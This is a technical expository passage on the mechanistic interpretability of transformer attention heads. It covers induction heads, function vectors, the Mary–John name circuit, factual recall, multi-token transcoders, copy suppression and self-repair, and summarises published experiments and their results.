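Zhang and colleagues describe the usual division of labour, in which heads route information, while MLP sub-blocks transform it and serve as a memory. An MLP's first weight matrix detects patterns in the stream, and its second writes what the model has stored about them. But the architecture does not limit recall and transformation to MLPs, since a head's OV circuit can change the information it copies. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by describing attention layers as both moving and processing information.

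### Induction heads in trained models

Researchers can read the induction circuit from the weights of a two-layer model, but in larger models they look for its behaviour instead. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by testing whether they find and copy the right token in a repeated random sequence.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name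 had occurred once. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The shared timing could have another cause. At this point in training, models might learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. Each head's key became a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

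$$k'_j = \beta\, k_j + (1-\beta)\, k_{j-1}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

The strongest evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning comes from ablations in small models. In attention-only models with up to six layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to depend on induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the ablation results only suggestive that induction heads are the main mechanism. They ran no ablations on their largest models.

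In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, some heads that meet the definition of an induction head on random tokens also match more abstract patterns. One attends from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in an earlier translation. Its direct effect on that word's logit is weak, perhaps because later layers have to process what it writes. Another head handles lists of labeled pairs such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

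### Heads that carry a description of the task

A prompt can define a task by example. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the answer is "late", which does not appear in the prompt, so a head cannot copy it from an earlier token.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for heads that carry information about the task itself. They ran GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer defined a task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average. A head mattered if this raised the probability of the correct answer. The sum of the average outputs $\bar{o}$ of the ten strongest heads, out of 448, is the function vector for task $t$:

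$$v_t = \sum_{n \in \text{top heads}} \bar{o}^{(n)}_t.$$

Each term is one head's share of an attention write, so the function vector sums parts of the writes from several layers. The researchers then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation.

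| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. For Llama 2 70B, the vector combined the outputs of 100 heads. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead of the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [query word] it usually means", GPT-J produced the query word's antonym within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

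Function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. This suggests that a function vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer itself. Under the logit lens, a function vector often promotes words of the right type, such as city names, but these words do not fully determine its effect. Two attention writes with the same top words can therefore affect the task differently.

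Either induction heads or the heads that carry function vectors could be responsible for learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Even so, heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

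This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on 19 example-based tasks fell only about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

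The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers identified them by their effect on answers and induction heads only by their attention pattern. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, so the result is not simply circular. It is also consistent with the original finding about the drop in loss over a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Evidently, induction heads help with prediction in long texts, and function-vector heads help infer a task from examples.

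In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed the other way. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test whether function-vector heads would still form if induction heads were prevented from forming.

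Other evidence points to a link between the two mechanisms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" in the intermediate layers, which attend mainly to the last item of each example. The outputs of these heads behave like function vectors by the causal measure Todd and colleagues used.

### Choosing between two names

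Induction heads and function vectors are mechanisms that many tasks share. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead followed one behaviour in GPT-2 small from the input to the answer, the choice of "Mary" in the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, and the logit of that name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. The study traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

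Their main tool was path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct path to a chosen later component. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, the later component relied on information from that head. Starting at the output and working backwards, they reconstructed these steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. Both record where the name occurred before.
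2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this record into the last token's stream.
3. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 use the record in their queries. It steers their attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The heads in the second step mainly move a position rather than a name. Changing only the position information in the first step's outputs reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88% as much as patching the second-step heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced the preference by less than 8% as much. The induction heads also play a different role here than in repeated text, because the circuit uses their output as a pointer.

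Name movers copy what they attend to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by a name mover's OV circuit, then applied the output layer to the result. The name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors, and it did. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last clause raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead lowered the rate from 0.7% to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

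The 26 heads preserved 87% of the difference between the two logits when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages. But removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. A head can evidently move the decisive information in normal operation without being necessary for the answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, but it is still incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

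The model also depends on its MLPs, since removing all of them left it unable to do the task. Removing any single MLP after the first layer left performance good. The researchers did not determine what the MLPs contribute.

Later work has described this circuit in more detail, mostly in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) retraced parts of it, found more redundant paths and identified features that the heads use to pass information to each other. In GPT-2 medium, Wang, Variengien and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the answer, but not all of these attend to the two names. The general pattern may carry over to larger models even if the exact circuit does not.

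### How a fact reaches the end of a sentence

In the example with Mary and John, the answer is already in the text. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to recall a fact from training. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how the answer reaches the last token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 statements per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

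"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocks attention between chosen pairs of tokens. Setting the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight $A_{ij}$ zero, so token $i$ receives nothing directly from token $j$ in that layer. Because the same information might cross in a neighbouring layer, the paper blocks each pair in several consecutive layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

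Blocking attention from the last token to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject.

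In between, the model adds information to the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and measured what share of the top 50 words occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive MLP writes in the early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention writes reduced it by less than 30%. This is some of the best evidence that MLPs do most of the recall.

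The last step depends mainly on attention. In GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top word of at least one attention write at the last token for 68.2% of statements, compared with 31.3% for MLP writes. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. On average, 2.15 attention sub-blocks per statement had the answer as their top word, or about three if we count only statements where at least one did. Several attention sub-blocks, not necessarily adjacent, can thus promote the same word at the same token.

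When the answer was the top word of an attention write, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own residual stream. The head had therefore selected one fact from many rather than simply passing on the most prominent word.

### Do attention heads store facts?

Some heads seem to add facts stored in their own weights. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embeddings of a subject's tokens by each head's OV circuit and read the results as words. At least one head had the answer among its top ten words in 30.2% of the cases where an attention write promoted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% of such cases in GPT-J. The weights of such a head connect the subject to the answer without an MLP. In GPT-2 XL, these connections were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. A head normally reads a processed vector rather than a bare embedding, so this result is better evidence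 of what a head's weights can do than of what the head does in a given sentence.

The balance between attention and MLP sub-blocks may also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and then restored one sub-block's original output. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token raised that probability most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs there also had a large effect.

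A second test gave a different result. In runs where they had restored the original stream, Choe and colleagues put back the corrupted output of one kind of sub-block in the layers that had seemed most important. The table shows how much of the recovered probability this removed.

| Model | Corrupted attention writes | Corrupted MLP writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
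| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, recall depends on MLPs as heavily in the Qwen models as in Llama. Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the many alternative paths through which attention can carry information. They put more trust in a third test, in which they zeroed either the attention writes or the MLP writes at the subject's last token over five layers. Zeroing early attention writes clearly reduced the number of plausible answers in most Qwen models, but it also did so in Llama 3.2 3B, and one of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

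Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers, but the tests show only that recall depends on those layers. Every fact could still be stored in the MLPs. Before an MLP can recognize a long name, attention has to bring information from the earlier parts of the name to its last token. Restoring an attention layer's output would supply this information, and zeroing the outputs of several consecutive layers would remove it. Corrupting attention in a few layers might do little because other layers can carry the same information. This explanation would fit all three tests, though it does not account for why the model families differ. The researchers suspect differences in architecture or in how the models split names into tokens.

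For factual recall, it is therefore a good first approximation to say that MLPs add most of the information about a subject and attention moves the relevant part to where the model uses it. This division of labour is not strict, because some heads associate subjects with answers through their own weights, and MLP writes at the last token promote the answer in almost a third of cases.

### Features spread over several heads

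The ablation and patching experiments treat the head as the basic unit. But a model could use several heads together to move one piece of information, so that no single head has a clear role. Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with multi-token transcoders, which are networks trained to predict what an attention sub-block writes to the residual stream from what it reads there. Unlike the sparse autoencoders they also trained, these networks explicitly represent the movement between tokens.

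Each feature $k$ has an activation $f_k(h_j)$ at every token $j$, an output direction $d_k$ and an attention pattern $B^{(k)}$ of its own. The predicted write at token $i$ is

$$\hat{a}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} B^{(k)}_{ij}\, f_k(h_j), \qquad B^{(k)}_{ij} = \lambda_{k0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_{n=1}^{H} \lambda_{kn}\, A^{(n)}_{ij}.$$

Here $A^{(n)}$ is the attention pattern of the model's $n$-th head, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The learned numbers $\lambda_{kn}$, which can be negative, determine how much the feature uses each head. The $\lambda_{k0}$ term lets a feature stay at its own token.

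A combination of heads can be more selective than any one of them alone. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and a feature is equally active at the first two tokens and inactive at the third. Either head alone would move the feature from both the first and second tokens. Subtracting the second head's weights from the first's leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the feature moves only from the first token. This subtraction corresponds to the two heads writing the feature in opposite directions.

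Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head, and it usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A more flexible network should do somewhat better in any case, so this difference alone is not decisive. But the restricted version's features also made less sense, since they often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. Together, these results are good evidence that models spread features across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise found attention to recent tokens spread over several heads.

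Many features of the unrestricted version were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked sentiment in passages where a negative statement is about to be reversed, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Induction features mostly used known induction heads, in similar proportions. Some features combined positive weight on the current token with negative weight on the previous one, which might help the model detect changes between adjacent tokens.

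Other features used only the current token. As expected, they were common when the transcoder predicted the stream after the whole layer, which includes the MLP's output. They were much rarer, but still present, when it predicted the attention write alone. Attention heads therefore do some processing without moving information between tokens, in addition to the component along the current token's own value that Zhai measured. This is another exception to the usual division of labour between attention and MLPs, though apparently a small one.

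The transcoders also provide evidence on whether where a head attends is independent of what it moves. The QK and OV circuits have separate weights, so a head could in principle move any kind of information along any path. If models used this freedom, features learned without regard to attention should work as well as features learned together with it. Jermyn and colleagues first compared transcoder features with sparse autoencoder features, passing each feature through the head that moved it most in the given text. The transcoder features looked only slightly cleaner, which the researchers call a "weak update" towards coupling between where heads attend and what they move.

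They then trained an autoencoder and had a single-head transcoder use its features unchanged. Except when very few features were active, this transcoder reconstructed the writes no better than an ordinary single-head transcoder, and often much worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret. Models thus seem to move particular kinds of information along particular paths, so studying attention patterns and OV circuits separately could miss part of what a head does. These results all come from one model, and the researchers describe them as preliminary.

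Jermyn and colleagues grouped attention features that used the heads in similar proportions and found that the group sizes varied smoothly, with many small groups and few large ones. The sizes showed no separation into two classes. One might expect two classes because a feature that recognizes a fixed word combination would need to move only one direction of the stream, while an induction feature that can copy any word would need to move many.

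### Why a head attends where it does

A multi-token transcoder takes its attention patterns from the model, so it cannot explain how they arise. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention writes cannot explain this either. This is a serious gap when the interesting part of the computation is choosing which token to attend to. For example, to answer a multiple-choice question, a head may only have to copy the letter of the option it attends to, in which case the attention scores determine whether the answer is right.

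Splitting the stream into features offers a way to explain these scores. Suppose the normalized stream at token $i$ is approximately a sum of features, with activations $f_p(i)$ and directions $e_p$. Substituting this into the QK circuit gives

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} \approx \sum_p \sum_q f_p(i)\, f_q(j)\;\, e_p^\top W_{QK}\, e_q.$$

The score is now a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. A high score might come mostly from a pair such as "a surname should follow" and "this is a surname". With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 pairs, so the approach is practical only if a few pairs account for most of the score.

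To avoid the large number of pairs, Jermyn and colleagues trained separate features for queries and keys and let each query feature interact with only one key feature. Roughly a thousand induction features made nearly all of the contribution, however many features they allowed. Some of these responded to more abstract properties than token identity, such as being a surname or a word for a direction. But the method could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features.

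Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later explained attention patterns through interactions between features. They added this information to attribution graphs, which show how features lead to a particular output. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) likewise writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each term acts like a rule that makes a certain output more or less likely when one feature occurs somewhere before another.

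In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces that queries and keys share. A head attends strongly to a token when the features of the token's key align with those of the query in such a subspace. After testing the method in a simplified setting, they used it in large language models to find subspaces for a word's semantic category and for binding, or keeping track of which items in a text belong together.

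Methods that explain why a head attends to a particular token are not yet standard. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how features influence one another, using attribution graphs that still hold the attention computation constant. These graphs can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there.

Explanations of single heads also depend on the text used to study them. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presents HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, with case studies from Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool was developed partly because earlier work found that a head can behave differently on varied text than on a specialized dataset. For example, induction heads in GPT-2 small copy tokens in repeated random text but supply a position when the model has to choose between the names Mary and John.

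## Attention heads that remove or offset earlier writes

Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so a head can remove something only by adding its negative. Some heads cancel what an earlier head wrote, and others lower the score of a word that earlier layers promoted. Both kinds of cancelling distort the usual measures of a head's importance. These measures can count a contribution that a later head removes, and removing a head can look harmless because the heads that were cancelling its effect then cancel less.

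### How a head deletes

Suppose a head puts all its attention on the current token, and leave normalization aside. Its output is then $W_{OV}\, h_i$. If the stream contains a component $c\,v$, where $v$ is an eigenvector of the OV circuit with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the head adds $\lambda c\,v$ and the component becomes

$$(1 + \lambda)\, c\, v.$$

An eigenvalue of −1 removes the component, −0.5 halves it, and −2 reverses its sign. For example, let the stream be (4, 2) and let the OV circuit have the eigenvalues −1 and −0.5:

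$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -4 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} -4 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first coordinate is gone and the second is half as large as before.

In a real model, how much of a component a head removes also depends on the attention weight and the normalization. Ignoring what the head copies from other tokens, it leaves a share $1 + A_{ii}\lambda / s_i$ of the component, where $A_{ii}$ is the current token's attention to itself, $\lambda$ is the factor by which the OV circuit scales the component, and $s_i$ is the root mean square of the stream. With $\lambda = -1$ and half the head's attention on the current token, half the component remains if $s_i = 1$ and three quarters if $s_i = 2$. Deletion will usually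 be approximate because the OV circuit is fixed while $s_i$ varies from token to token.

A head can also delete a component from the current token's residual stream without attending to that token. If the normalized streams of all tokens contain the same component, the head writes the same multiple of it regardless of its attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to 1.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components perform "memory management" by clearing parts of the crowded residual stream for later use. They had seen attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative OV eigenvalues, and MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They described these observations as hints and added that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

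### An early head whose output disappears

A four-layer transformer called gelu-4l contains a clear case of deletion. Head 2 of layer 0 writes a vector $b$ that seems to carry information about position, although its exact function is unknown. The ratio $(h \cdot b)/\lVert b \rVert^2$ measures how much of $b$ a later stream $h$ still contains. Across 300 texts from the model's training data, the median ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1 and fell to about 0 after the attention sub-block of layer 2. Six heads in that sub-block wrote vectors with negative components along $b$, and their combined ratio was −0.90.

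These heads respond to the early head's output through V-composition with a negative sign. Subtracting $b$ from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, stopped most of the deletion.

Direct logit attribution gives misleading results for such a head. After "I went to university at Michigan", gelu-4l predicts "State", and the method attributes a substantial part of that prediction to the early head. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changes its contribution, so the head can't be responding to the mention of a university. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of other heads that scored high on such prompts. The experimenters chose the prompts to expose the problem, but the cancellation also appeared in ordinary text. Over about 30,000 positions, the early head's contribution had a correlation of −0.72 with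 the contribution of the layer 2 heads' output derived from it. The correlation with their whole output was only −0.16, presumably because these heads also have other functions.

The shares still sum exactly to the logit here. The early head's positive share and the later heads' negative shares nearly cancel, and the error comes from interpreting one of them alone.

It is unclear how common it is for heads in larger models to remove or offset earlier writes. Wang found that later heads often do not copy what earlier heads wrote, which suggests that most heads do not remove or offset the writes of most other heads.

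### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing head is head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that it lowers the logit of a word that the model currently predicts if that word appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the early layers favour "love". The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. It attends to "love" because its query reflects the model's current prediction, and its OV circuit writes against the word it attends to.

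Both halves of this mechanism are visible in the weights. When McDougall and colleagues used a word's unembedding vector as the query, the key for the same word scored highest for 95.7% of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The match was much weaker when they built the query from a token's ordinary early representation, so the head responds to predictions in particular, not to any similar vector. GPT-2's use of one table for both embedding and unembedding could otherwise explain the match.

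To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything else from its output. They kept contributions only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the model predicted most strongly at that point, and kept only the part of each contribution that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the model's output distribution with the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 for identical distributions:

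$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}} = 76.9\%.$$

The figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its influence on the loss. Restricting only which tokens the head attends to preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes. The account also doesn't explain when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

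Researchers had already found this head in narrower tasks. It lowers the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John, and it works against induction on repeated random text. Some heads seem to favour true statements over false ones in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) tests whether these heads suppress copying in general, in which case they would also suppress a true statement.

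Such heads may exist because models first learn to copy too readily and then learn to correct this. The order of events in training fits this explanation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that, in a model with 160 million parameters, copying heads first had a clear effect at step 1,800 and suppressing heads at step 6,000. Suppressing heads may also improve calibration, since removing the direct effect of head 7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

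McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes another kind of suppressing head in two newer models, one Qwen and one Llama. These heads counteract a shift in the logits of certain names, but at most 2% of their effect comes from the name's occurrence in the text. Patching them raised the shift to 111–127% of its normal size in Qwen and 103–110% in Llama. The Llama range overlaps with the 94–106% for random heads, so the evidence there is weaker.

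### Self-repair

When researchers remove the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, later components make up most of the loss. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it for a single head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, its share of the correct word's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

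McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's attention write with writes from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP sub-blocks, which normally lower the top word's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout.

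Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models in several families and found self-repair on ordinary text, mainly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a head that had been increasing it. Self-repair did not seem to compensate for removing previous-token or induction heads, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

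### The part due to normalization

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron. If $s$ and $s'$ are the final normalization factors before and after the ablation, and every other component's output stays the same, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a write that points along the stream shortens the stream, so $s'$ is smaller than $s$ and the normalization enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $s/s'$ is 1.02. The first term, which comes from the 2% change in scale, is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

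Rushing and Nanda could observe this mechanism in isolation in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, because Pythia computes attention and MLP in parallel and only normalization follows the last layer. They also tested another last-layer head on the tokens where it mattered most. The normalization factor fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with one from another text, and in every case when they set it to zero. Across many layers and models, normalization restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this number a rough indication because ratios on single tokens can be extreme, and they had to cap them at 0% and 100%.

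Normalization played a smaller role in other experiments. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads that retrieve the answer in the task with two names from GPT-2 XL. Of the 0.97 logits that the model recovered, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression and 0.14 from normalization. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. They replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, and this replacement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. The importance of normalization thus depends partly on the kind of intervention.

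### Backup or released opposition?

The rest of self-repair comes from components that change their output. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The later component contributes 0.7 to self-repair just by no longer subtracting that amount.

Copy suppression contributes to self-repair because the suppressing heads have less to suppress when the name movers no longer promote "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task in GPT-2 small to two such heads. Backup heads account for much of the rest. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so removing the name movers makes them attend to the name more and copy it.

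Single MLP neurons can have a similar effect. On more than 40% of the tokens where one late head in Llama 7B mattered most, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons differed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that all such responses beyond normalization may be opposition or support that already exists in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. One or two MLP neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1, its normal value, through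 0 to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a nearly straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ counteracts the signal at all strengths, and does so less when the signal is weaker. A backup component that switches on only after damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths well.

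Most of the evidence for attention heads comes from GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed the law, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism, at least for this task. Rushing and Nanda had also noticed that the supposed backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing removed. These heads have their own function, but the name movers usually perform it first.

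### Larger models may repair less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models on 2,000 sentences about two people. They removed enough of the retrieval heads' output to reduce their direct contribution by about 0.8 logits in each model, then measured how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell. In a second run, they also held the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, so that these outputs could not change in response to the removal.

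| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than they lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a third of its loss, partly because larger models had less suppression to release. In the intact models, copy-suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits at 410 million parameters and by 0.2 at 12 billion. The larger models still respond to damage, as the last column shows, but the net effect is smaller. The helpful part of the response was spread over 34 heads in the largest model, compared with one in Pythia 1B, and some of the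 changes may cancel out.

The trend also appeared in Meta's OPT models, but it concerns only one task. On factual prompts, Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss, roughly twice the share that Pythia 6.9B restored. The experiments removed different things from different models, so size alone does not determine how much a model repairs.

### What an ablation measures

Self-repair makes ablation understate a head's normal contribution, while cancellation by later components makes direct logit attribution overstate it. A large gap between the two measures is a reason to look for either effect.

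Rushing and Nanda consider the problem manageable when the goal is to find the components involved in a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when their effects are considerably underestimated. The problem is most serious on narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete, and for components of borderline importance. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalization factor fixed, or using path patching. Ablating a head together with its likely substitutes can also reveal contributions that ablating the head alone hides.

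Averaging over many prompts also makes self-repair harder to measure. Ahmad and colleagues show that ablating a component, by setting it to zero or to its average, changes its signal by a different amount in each prompt. Ablation may weaken the signal in one prompt and reverse it in another, so some of the noise in measured self-repair could come from the ablation method.

### Attention or MLPs?

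The cosines between writes in Llama 3.1 8B suggest that, on average, MLPs cancel more of the earlier writes than attention does. The Chinchilla experiment suggests the same for later layers. After ablations in early layers, changes in attention made up more of the response, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the top word's logit.

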